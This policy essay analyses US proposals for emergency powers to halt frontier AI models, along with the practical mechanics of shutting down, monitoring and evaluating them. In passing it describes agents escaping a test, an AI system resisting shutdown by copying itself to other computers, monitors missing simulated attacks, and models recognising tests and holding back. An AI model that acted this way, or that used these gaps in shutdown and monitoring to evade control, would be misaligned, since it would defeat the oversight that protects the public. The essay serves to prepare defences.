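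The bill would also probably not have covered the July attack that inspired it. The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only technology that a company offers to others and earns at least $500 million a year from. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test was over once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But "other structured testing" has no such condition, and the question should be settled before an attack.

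The FRONTIER Act allows an order before any harm occurs if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helps with weapons, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes control. The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally. The July attack did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that something much worse could soon follow. Congress could not settle how strong that argument should have to be just by choosing a number of deaths.

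### What an order may do

A drafter also has to list the permitted actions. If the only permitted action is to shut down a model completely, officials will hesitate to use the power early, when a small restriction might be enough.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, but a law cannot supply the engineering needed to make a shutdown work.

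The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, wholly or in part. An order can apply only to certain people or purposes, or only while a stated safeguard is missing. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. If the Anthropic models had met the bill's test in June, the Secretary could have barred hacking-related use until Anthropic fixed the flaw, while still allowing other uses.

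Orders under both bills apply to one company at a time, so neither bill would give anyone the power to halt AI systems across whole sectors, which Gruetzemacher proposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, orders also bind anyone who knowingly helps the company break them, but in practice they couldn't be enforced against a thief with a stolen copy of the model. These gaps are probably worth accepting at first, since shutting down a whole sector by mistake would do far more harm than a mistaken order to one company.

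California's recommendations and the Senate draft mix emergency powers with ordinary regulation. The recommendations would let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor, and the Senate draft would let the government block a model's release. Both might be good policy, but they are preventive measures that would be in use all the time and would need normal rulemaking, with evidence and public comment. Including them among emergency powers would make it harder to keep those powers narrow.

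### Duration, review and compensation

The FRONTIER Act sets out a timetable for each order:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
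3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. The Secretary can't issue another like it unless the facts have materially changed.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order must also state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met. Congress gets a copy within three days.

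Oversight is weakest in the first 45 days, when courts may not review a provisional order except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn about a provisional order until it has ended.

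The AI Kill Switch Act has nearly the opposite strengths. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the request is denied if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can go straight to a federal appeals court. But the order has no end date, and the department doesn't have to lift it when the danger passes. The court also has no deadline, so a company that files on the first day could still be waiting for a ruling a year later.

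Officials can't always avoid issuing a mistaken emergency order, but drafters can limit its cost by setting an end date. In the illustrative shutdown procedure, a false activation cost $2 billion. Suppose that sum represents 100 days of a mistaken government order at $20 million a day. If the order had to end after 45 days, it would cost $900 million, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.06% a year to about 0.04%. If it lasted two years, it would cost $14.6 billion, and the break-even probability would rise to about 0.31%.

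Neither bill offers compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but temporary restrictions on using property often don't count as taking it. In a 2002 case about land near Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking, so an AI company shut down for 45 days should not expect to be paid.

There is a good argument for compensating companies anyway in some cases. Without compensation, the official who gives the order bears none of the cost of a mistake, and a company that fears an unpaid shutdown has a reason to report less. But the government should not reward a company for building something dangerous, and a potential $2 billion bill might stop an official from acting in a real emergency. A reasonable compromise is to pay only when a reviewer finds that the evidence was inadequate at the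 time, and to pay from a central fund instead of the department's budget. Companies would still bear the cost of mistaken orders that were reasonable given the evidence at the time.

The last provision to draft is a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Neither House bill includes one for its emergency authority. AI changes fast enough to justify one even if nobody abuses the power. For example, the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods made dangerous models possible with less computing, the law would not cover them until Congress amended it. A sunset clause would at least force Congress to revisit the law.

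*Governing AI R&D*, a 2025 legal analysis, suggests that a drafter can't leave emergency powers entirely to an agency, because authority to restrict dangerous AI has to come from Congress. It adds that approval requirements may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. It cites as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress wrote for another technology with catastrophic risks.

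### The case against

Opponents think careful drafting misses the real danger. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI catastrophe threatens to normalize emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) add that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Given that fear, a president who declared an AI emergency could expect some public support even if the evidence was poor.

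The American record supports Frazier. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites research that found more than 130 powers a president can use after declaring a national emergency, most of which require little more than a signature. In 1976 a Senate committee was appalled to find four national emergencies in effect, and Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to control them. The Cato Institute more recently counted 50, some of them decades old, which shows that a temporary power can become permanent. Many of the 50 rest on a law that lets presidents impose economic sanctions, so the count doesn't mean that 50 crises are disrupting American life.

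For a long time, presidents rarely declared emergencies outside sanctions law. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes a period with only five such declarations, all in response to sudden events such as the attacks of September 11 and Hurricane Katrina. That ended in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money. Illegal crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said, "I didn't need to do this." The earlier restraint was a habit that the law did not enforce. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin conclude that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks".

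This argument is stronger for AI for two reasons. First, the public could tell if a president invented a hurricane, but an AI emergency might consist of test results that only a company and a few officials have seen, and acting early means acting before any harm is visible. Second, a power to shut down AI models is also a power over tools that more than a billion people use to find information. An official could pressure a company to change what its model says about a politician by threatening a shutdown order, and a court would have no order to review.

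*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, tests across countries whether emergency powers save lives, as their supporters usually claim. Nine in ten countries have constitutions with emergency provisions, a figure that the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022) also gives. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared how much each constitution strengthens the executive in an emergency with the number of people killed in natural disasters, controlling for the severity of the disasters. More people died where the executive gained more power, especially where governments could declare an emergency easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected strong powers to reduce deaths. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

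That result is a reason to doubt that authority leads to a better response, but it is only a correlation. Countries with unstable politics may write stronger emergency powers and also have worse hospitals and roads, and controlling for the severity of a disaster doesn't remove that problem. The constitutions in the study also let governments suspend rights and rule whole countries by decree, while the House bills let an official restrict one company's model. The study is therefore better evidence about how governments behave with broad powers than about whether a narrow order would work.

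### Whether safeguards would hold

Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, defend some uses of emergency power in "Emergency Powers for Good". Schmidt and Kimbrell, in "Unlawful Actions for Good", accuse them of excusing unlawful acts whose aims they like. Chachko and Linos replied on the legal blog Notice & Comment that their test for such uses is meant for courts in stable democracies, where judges actively review emergency measures and clear sunset provisions limit them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether judicial review and sunset provisions work, and the evidence differs for each.

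**Narrow scope** helps only if the words are hard to stretch. A limit such as $1 billion of damage is easy to stretch when the damage is only forecast, because the forecast is a matter of opinion. The FRONTIER Act's better protection is its requirement that the order name the model, describe the danger and state what would end it. An official can still exaggerate the danger, but others can check the written claim. A narrow definition may also exclude the next real emergency, as the AI Kill Switch Act's definition would probably have excluded the last one.

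**Automatic expiry** works when extending the power is difficult. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, which presidents routinely do. Expiry does little to limit a power when the person who declared the emergency can also renew it. The FRONTIER Act's orders have some of this weakness, because the Secretary writes each new finding, but they are stronger because a court can review each renewal.

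**Legislative renewal** requires supporters of an emergency, rather than its opponents, to gather the votes. Congress can now vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the attempt, as Trump did in 2019. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition, although by then it was three years old. Under the Cato Institute's proposal, a declaration would end within about 20 days unless Congress approved it, and would then need a new vote every year. The border wall emergency would almost certainly have ended under that rule. A bill that would require approval after 30 days passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with a single vote against, but according to Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress.

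Legislatures also renew powers without properly examining them. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Requiring a vote on every AI order would work poorly anyway, because most members of Congress could not judge the technical evidence and some would treat the vote as a verdict on the company. It makes more sense for Congress to decide every few years whether to renew the power itself, using a record of past orders, and for courts to handle individual orders.

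**Fast judicial review** is the most important safeguard for the company and the one the two bills handle worst. The June export controls were imposed and lifted within a month, less time than the FRONTIER Act allows for an administrative hearing. A company in Anthropic's position could have lost weeks of business without reaching a judge. Judges tend to defer to the government on security matters, so earlier review would not stop every bad order. But an official who has to show a judge some evidence within a week will probably collect it before signing the order.

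None of these safeguards does much to stop officials from threatening to issue an order. Requiring officials to record every contact in which they mention a possible order, and to give the record to Congress, would help a little.

### Calm or panic

An emergency law can be unsafe even when it is written in calm rather than in a panic. Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act as a reform and had time to see the problem, but it still left the president in charge of renewal. The number of emergencies then rose from four to 50.

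Another problem is that a government with a strict emergency law can still rush a looser one through during a crisis, as Britain did in 2020. Its existing law, drafted in calmer times, had a 30-day limit and required an early vote in Parliament. For Covid-19, ministers instead asked Parliament for a new law, the Coronavirus Act, which passed within a week and contained powers that could last two years. They had a fair reason, since the older law is meant for emergencies that leave no time to legislate.

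If governments can still improvise, a new AI power may just add to the 130 that already exist. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. This clause is the best answer to Frazier because it takes power away from the president as well as giving some to the Secretary.

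The clause applies only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could avoid it by citing a smaller danger, or an ordinary export concern, and using the older laws. The June controls might have been legal under the clause for that reason. Congress could close most of this loophole by extending the clause to any emergency restriction on a model for safety reasons, although it would still have to allow ordinary sanctions and export rules.

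Without a new law, officials facing an AI emergency would probably use whichever statute was quickest, as they did in June. The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be an improvement on that, even as introduced. It would be considerably safer with a court hearing within about a week of a provisional order and a sunset clause that ended the power after perhaps five years unless Congress voted to keep it. Both changes would cost almost nothing, and neither would delay the first order.

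## Making sure a shutdown order can be carried out

An emergency order stops an AI system only if someone who receives it can turn the system off. The best test of this so far is the June 2026 order against Anthropic's two newest models. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* describes it as the first federal action to switch off a leading AI model already on the market. The White House phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to disable the models. The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m., according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off every customer by the next day.

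The order worked because Anthropic was willing to comply and could block access itself. But a developer may have no control over a copy of its model that a customer runs, and the owner of a data center may not know which tenant's machines are running the model.

### The shutdown ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what American officials could do if a developer would not or could not stop an AI system. It arranges the possible responses in six escalating steps, ending with the most costly and least precise.

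| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
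| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centers | Many private companies must all act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the facility off from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system can also use computers abroad |

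OpenAI never had to go beyond the third step in July 2026.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a middle range of cases, where nobody can shut down a moderately dangerous system's software but people can identify the hardware it runs on. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilization. The obstacles matter in the middle range because a utility's lawyers would have good reason to refuse an order with no clear legal basis if most people couldn't yet see the danger.

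In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to stop the agent, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Officials would have to find the firm and the data center, and go to court if both refused to act. Open-weight models create the same problem without a license, because anyone can download and run them.

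The voluntary steps can fail if the developer fears the commercial or legal consequences, has no technical means of stopping the system, or finds its tools compromised. They can also fail if people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a system resisting shutdown might cause several of these failures at once. They add that it might move to other computers before an order arrived, and cutting the power would then be unlikely to work.

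### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut a data center's power. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and were not written for a world in which activity inside one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refused to help, the realistic route would be a court order, which could come too late.

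The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the right building, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to act. Finding the building is hard because running a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

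The government can already move data centers off the grid quickly to prevent blackouts. During a cold snap in January 2026, the Energy Secretary authorized PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to Virginia, to direct data centers and factories to switch to backup generators, according to Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes a similar order for another grid operator during a July heat wave. An official who used such an order against an AI system would be using a law made for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did in June, and the computers would keep running on backup generators.

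Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. PJM lists three sudden transfers to backup power in the same part of Virginia, in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the first in detail. On July 10, 2024, a faulty power line made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds, and data centers moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their own supplies.

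Data centers' backup power supplies work in two stages. Batteries or flywheels take over instantly and run until diesel generators start. Some data centers also count voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they disconnect from the grid until someone reconnects them by hand. In 2024, this kept most of the disconnected demand off the grid for hours.

These buildings are therefore designed to keep running when they lose grid power. To stop the computers, someone would also have to stop the generators or wait for them to run out of fuel. An operator willing to stop the generators can presumably turn off the servers directly, with little need to involve the utility. If the operator is unwilling, officials need authority to enter the building, and writing that into law is more useful than giving them authority to disconnect it from the grid.

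A sudden disconnection also disturbs the grid, because power stations briefly produce more electricity than customers are using. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3,000 megawatts of data center demand disappeared after a line failed in Virginia. The resulting jump in voltage made more data centers disconnect, bringing the total to about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss that PJM, the grid operator, has had. That was less than 4% of demand on its system. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, while the standards allow 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. Disconnecting one building would be a much smaller problem, but an order to disconnect a whole region's data centers would need planning with the grid operator.

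Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to stop their models. But in the paper's example, the developer has no control over the copy that needs to be stopped.

Contracts could close some of that gap cheaply. A developer could license a model only to firms that agree to stop it on request and show that they can. A data center's leases could let the operator switch off a tenant's machines at once in a defined emergency. Without such a clause, an operator that acted quickly might breach its contract, and renegotiating the lease during an emergency would be hard.

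### A shutdown procedure and how to rehearse it

Somani and colleagues at RAND recommend that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, define in advance how staff should escalate a problem, and hold regular training exercises. They consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and they want more research on containment.

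1. List every place where the model runs. A developer's list should include copies in training and testing, copies at cloud providers and copies that customers host, each with the name of somebody who can stop it. OpenAI reported every workload stopped on July 23, then found another version of the model six days later. A data center operator needs to know which machines each tenant uses and how to keep the generators from restarting them.
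2. Name a person who can order a shutdown, and a deputy with the same authority. On June 12 it took up to an hour and a quarter to get Anthropic's chief executive on the phone with senior officials, according to a person close to the company quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic offered other leaders in the meantime. A deputy is much more useful if the people likely to call already know that the deputy can decide.
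3. Map what depends on the model, including the tools that responders would use. When Facebook went offline in October 2021, the failure also disabled internal tools that its engineers needed to fix it. An AI company that uses one model to monitor others could lose its monitors in the same shutdown.
4. Rehearse on paper. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through an emergency without touching any system. Microsoft, in its guidance on AI incidents, recommends at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. It also recommends a written plan for each stage, with a named owner and conditions for starting and finishing.
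5. Hold a live drill on part of the system. Staff should use the real commands and the real chain of authority, at a time when customers have had warning and a fallback is ready.
6. Time every stage separately, from the alarm to the decision, from the decision to the command, and from the command to proof that the model has stopped.
7. Record each failure, assign somebody to fix it, and repeat the stage that failed.

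The tabletop exercise should come before the live drill because it is cheap and reveals obvious problems, such as a missing phone number or two managers who each think the other is in charge. It can't show whether a shutdown command works. Data centers are used to rehearsing how to keep servers on when the power fails, so an operator should not assume that a good record in those tests means it could shut a tenant down.

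There may be little time to carry out a shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A pause might therefore begin an hour after detection. In the earlier illustration, a prepared company took two hours to halt a dangerous system. To match that, even with immediate detection, OpenAI would have one hour left to stop every copy and confirm that each had stopped.

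A drill on part of the system can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 servers and the stop command fails on one in 200. A drill on 50 servers chosen at random has about a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a full shutdown would leave about five servers running. Faults are also likely to cluster in unusual places, such as an old test environment that nobody has updated. Testing a few servers from every cloud provider, hardware type and test environment is therefore better than testing the same number chosen at random. The drill should end with a search for copies of the model that are missing from the list.

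Very little is publicly known about drills for AI emergencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a tabletop exercise in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. The exercise was good practice for making decisions with poor information, but it did not require anyone to shut down a server. No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a timed live drill.

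Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that a large developer can withdraw a model from all its customers within about a day of a government demand. After its July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release, according to SecurityWeek. This shows that a company can stop and restart valuable work, but OpenAI chose the moment, so the pause is weak evidence of how quickly a company could stop.

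Companies have little incentive to do this work when most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha considers this a structural problem, in a separate paper from the one on capability-based planning. Publishing how long each company's shutdown drills take would help a little, since customers and regulators could then compare companies.

### Automatic halts and deliberate escalation

A procedure also has to specify which steps happen automatically. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, which reset quickly, for accidents, and slower, deliberate escalation against a system that resists. More severe measures in that escalation would need approval from more senior officials.

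Automatic halts have mostly worked well in other industries. The American stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. But a badly chosen threshold can make a fall worse. China introduced a similar rule with lower thresholds in January 2016, and suspended it within a week after traders appeared to rush to sell before the next halt.

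A reactor trip, also called a SCRAM, drives control rods into the core within seconds to stop the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods up, so they fall into place if the power fails. Gruetzemacher wants AI to follow the same principle, so that the system disconnects if somebody tampers with a circuit-breaker or it breaks. Reactors also show that a quick shutdown may not prevent a disaster. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down anyway because the tsunami knocked out their cooling.

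These precedents are good evidence that organizations can build automatic halts and trust them, but weaker evidence that an AI company could choose the right trigger. A falling share index and the pressure in a reactor are easy to measure, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI system is out of control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic reported for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, using 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. An automatic halt connected to those monitors would not have stopped the attacks they missed.

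OpenAI nevertheless aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Whether that is wise depends on how much each procedure shuts down. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for shutting off power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would be so damaging. Mistakenly pausing a single test run would do far less damage. If each mistaken pause cost a hypothetical $10,000, a company could make 100 of them a year for $1 million, while the mistaken company-wide shutdown in the running example costs $2 billion. It makes sense to automate small, reversible halts and leave large ones to a named person.

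This is also what RAND's advice that containment should be flexible means in practice. A company with only one switch must choose between doing nothing and stopping everything. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. The product also blocks the login credentials the agent needs. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) called the June order a blunt instrument, but Anthropic's controls were also blunt because they could not single out foreign users.

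A fail-safe design can also shut down AI systems when there is no emergency. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorization. If the authorization service broke down, every customer relying on those chips could lose its AI system at once. A grace period would protect customers from short breakdowns, but a dangerous system could keep running for just as long. Designers would need a period longer than the outages they expected but shorter than the emergencies they feared, and there may not be one.

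Restarting needs as much care as stopping, because the danger will return if people reconnect a system before removing the cause. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers restart in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while staff run their checks. Somebody will lose money for as long as the shutdown lasts and may push to restart early, so the procedure should state who can approve the restart and what evidence that person needs.

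### What stops when the model stops

Every shutdown also takes the model away from people using it for worthwhile work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries after Anthropic disabled its models in June. Such models help companies find and fix flaws in their software, so a shutdown meant to prevent hacking also took a tool away from defenders.

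The damage was limited because the models were only three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on them. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models. Switching off a model that a hospital had used for a year would be much harder. Staff might have forgotten the old way of working, and the hospital might have stopped paying for the software that the model replaced.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. They note that when a model fails at a bank, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, but if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, customers might lose power or water. Data centers in turn need electricity, water and telecommunications, so a shutdown that disrupted a power company could also disable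 the computers that responders needed. New York's auditors have also seen a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

A fallback can be an earlier version of the model, a model from another company, ordinary software or people working by hand. The best choice depends on how long the service can be interrupted. A hospital might manage for a day without an AI system that writes up doctors' notes, but not for even a few minutes without one that monitors patients' vital signs. For each use, the hospital should write down the longest interruption it can tolerate and check that the fallback can start within that time. This is ordinary continuity planning, which keeps an organization's essential functions running through a disaster.

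The fallback must also keep working during the emergency that caused the shutdown. A second supplier is no help if it resells the same model or rents space in the same data center. An older version from the same developer may have the same flaw. Hugging Face's fallback in July worked because it came from another company and needed no permission from the first supplier. If people could die without a service, at least one of its fallbacks should work without an advanced AI model.

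Developers could keep a simpler model on separate machines for essential customers, such as hospitals and utilities, and switch those customers to it when a shutdown begins. This would be safer than exempting them, which would leave the dangerous model running inside some of the most sensitive organizations in the country. A live drill can test the fallback at the same time as the shutdown if a few of these customers agree to use it for an hour.

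Fallbacks are valuable even if no real emergency occurs. In the running example, if customers' fallbacks halved the cost of a false activation, the average loss would fall by $5 million a year and the break-even probability would drop from 0.06% to 0.04%. On these illustrative numbers, fallbacks would pay for themselves if they cost less than $5 million a year in total.

They also make a real shutdown more likely to happen in time. Gruetzemacher expects officials to authorize severe measures more readily if they know the harm will be manageable. The same should be true of a duty manager at an AI company, who will hesitate much longer over a shutdown that might interrupt patient care than over one that moves hospitals to a slower system. If a company tells its staff to shut down quickly but has never asked its customers how a shutdown would affect them, the staff will probably wait.

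Pendleton and colleagues want operators of critical infrastructure to build in resilience now, before it becomes too difficult or expensive. They expect AI to gradually replace human labor, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. For example, a water company's written manual procedure will be useless once the last employee who knows how to work the valves has retired.

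## Holding evaluation capacity in reserve

A company that has stopped a dangerous model needs evidence before it can safely restart the model, and other developers need to know whether to stop theirs. An emergency evaluation has to establish within days what the model can do, whether other models have the same fault, and whether a proposed fix works.

To measure what a system can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it hard tasks and compare its scores with those of earlier models. The scores show only the minimum it can do, because it may fail a task if the evaluators gave it poor tools, or if it recognized the test and held back. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a model can tell when it is being tested and the evaluators doubt that they could catch it lying. Evaluators should therefore also read the records of what the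 system did during the incident.

Checking whether models share a fault requires running the same tests on other companies' models. When Anthropic and Meta searched their own records after the July 2026 attack, each decided for itself how thorough to be. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could run the same tests on all of them.

To check a fix, evaluators reproduce the failure, apply the fix and try again many times. If a model gets through 300 independent runs without failing, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and even 0.1% may be too high. A fault that affects one agent in 1,000 would have a 70% chance of appearing at least once among the roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July.

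A fix that works on one model may also fail on the next. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). An emergency finding should therefore name the exact model version it covers and lapse when the developer changes that version.

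### What has to exist beforehand

Evaluators can't do any of this in three days if they start with nothing. They need cleared staff, computing, access agreements with developers, test suites, and baseline results from earlier models.

Security clearance can take months. It matters especially in the United States, where the government has classified its benchmarks for frontier models, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An outside expert without clearance could not run those tests, even in an emergency.

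A model that has broken out of its developer's systems may not be safe to test on ordinary rented machines, so evaluators need isolated computers for copies they run themselves. If the model has to stay on the developer's servers, evaluators need an agreement about who pays and whether the developer can watch their work.

An access agreement should also specify how soon evaluators get access after they are called. It should cover unreleased versions and versions without safeguards, the model's chain of thought, incident logs, staff interviews, and what the evaluators may publish. If such an agreement had been in place in July, a 72-hour evaluation could have finished six days before the outside investigators first visited OpenAI.

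Shared software makes it easier to borrow staff. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests. Someone who knows Inspect can start work on the first day. Some of the tests should stay private, because a model trained on them would get a misleading score.

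Baseline results show whether a score is new or alarming. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Suppose an emergency evaluation found a dangerous new hacking ability in a closed model released in July. With that baseline, officials could estimate the same day that an open-weight model with a similar ability might be available for anyone to download between November and February. Without it, they would first have to test the open-weight models.

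### How many people an emergency needs

As an illustration, suppose an incident requires 600 evaluator-hours of work within 72 hours: 240 to measure what the system can do, 200 to test other models and 160 to check a fix. One person working 12 hours a day can work 36 hours in that time, so the job needs 17 people.

If an agency has 40 evaluators and 90% of them are committed to other work, only 4 are free. They can supply 144 hours, which isn't enough to finish even the smallest of the three jobs. All three jobs would take them twelve and a half days.

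A serious incident could plausibly take 600 hours of work. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, or 216 hours if each worked 12 hours a day. They presumably also worked elsewhere, but they were reconstructing one incident and did not have to test several companies' models.

Seventeen is also a minimum. If everyone loses an hour a day to handing work over between shifts, the job needs 19 people. If one person in six is also ill or unreachable, the list needs 23 names. The mix of skills matters too. An agency with only 12 hacking specialists can't assign 17 to a hacking emergency, even if they all stop their other work.

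The agency needs 13 more people to reach the minimum of 17. The table compares three ways to find them. It assumes that an evaluator costs $400,000 a year for 220 working days and that the agency holds two one-day drills a year. It also assumes that an outside evaluator charges $50,000 a year to be on call and that a third of the outside evaluators will be unavailable on the day of an emergency.

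| Way to find 13 people | Illustrative cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hire 13 evaluators and keep them idle | $5.2 million a year | They get out of practice, and good ones leave |
| Let 13 of the 36 busy evaluators drop routine work | $50,000 a year for drills, plus $70,000 of lost work per emergency | Other safety testing falls behind |
| Keep 20 outside evaluators on call | $1 million a year, plus fees when they work | Other clients may need them at the same time |

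Interruptible work is by far the cheapest option, but the agency has to decide in advance which work can stop. Writing papers, building tools and training staff can usually wait three days. Pre-release testing of a model is harder to interrupt, because the developer may release the model on schedule anyway. A little over a third of the agency's busy staff would need to be on work that can wait, and developers should know beforehand that their test results might be late.

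Outside evaluators are most useful for supplying rare skills and replacing people who can't come. Relying on them for most of the team would repeat the mistake American hospitals made with masks. If several companies' models had the same fault, companies and governments would all call the same few organizations. A contract should therefore say who has first claim on an evaluator's time.

On these numbers, the agency should take most of the 13 people from work that can be interrupted and use outsiders to fill gaps. It only needs to keep one person on standby, a duty officer who can start the evaluation at night.

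### Whether reserved experts are wasted

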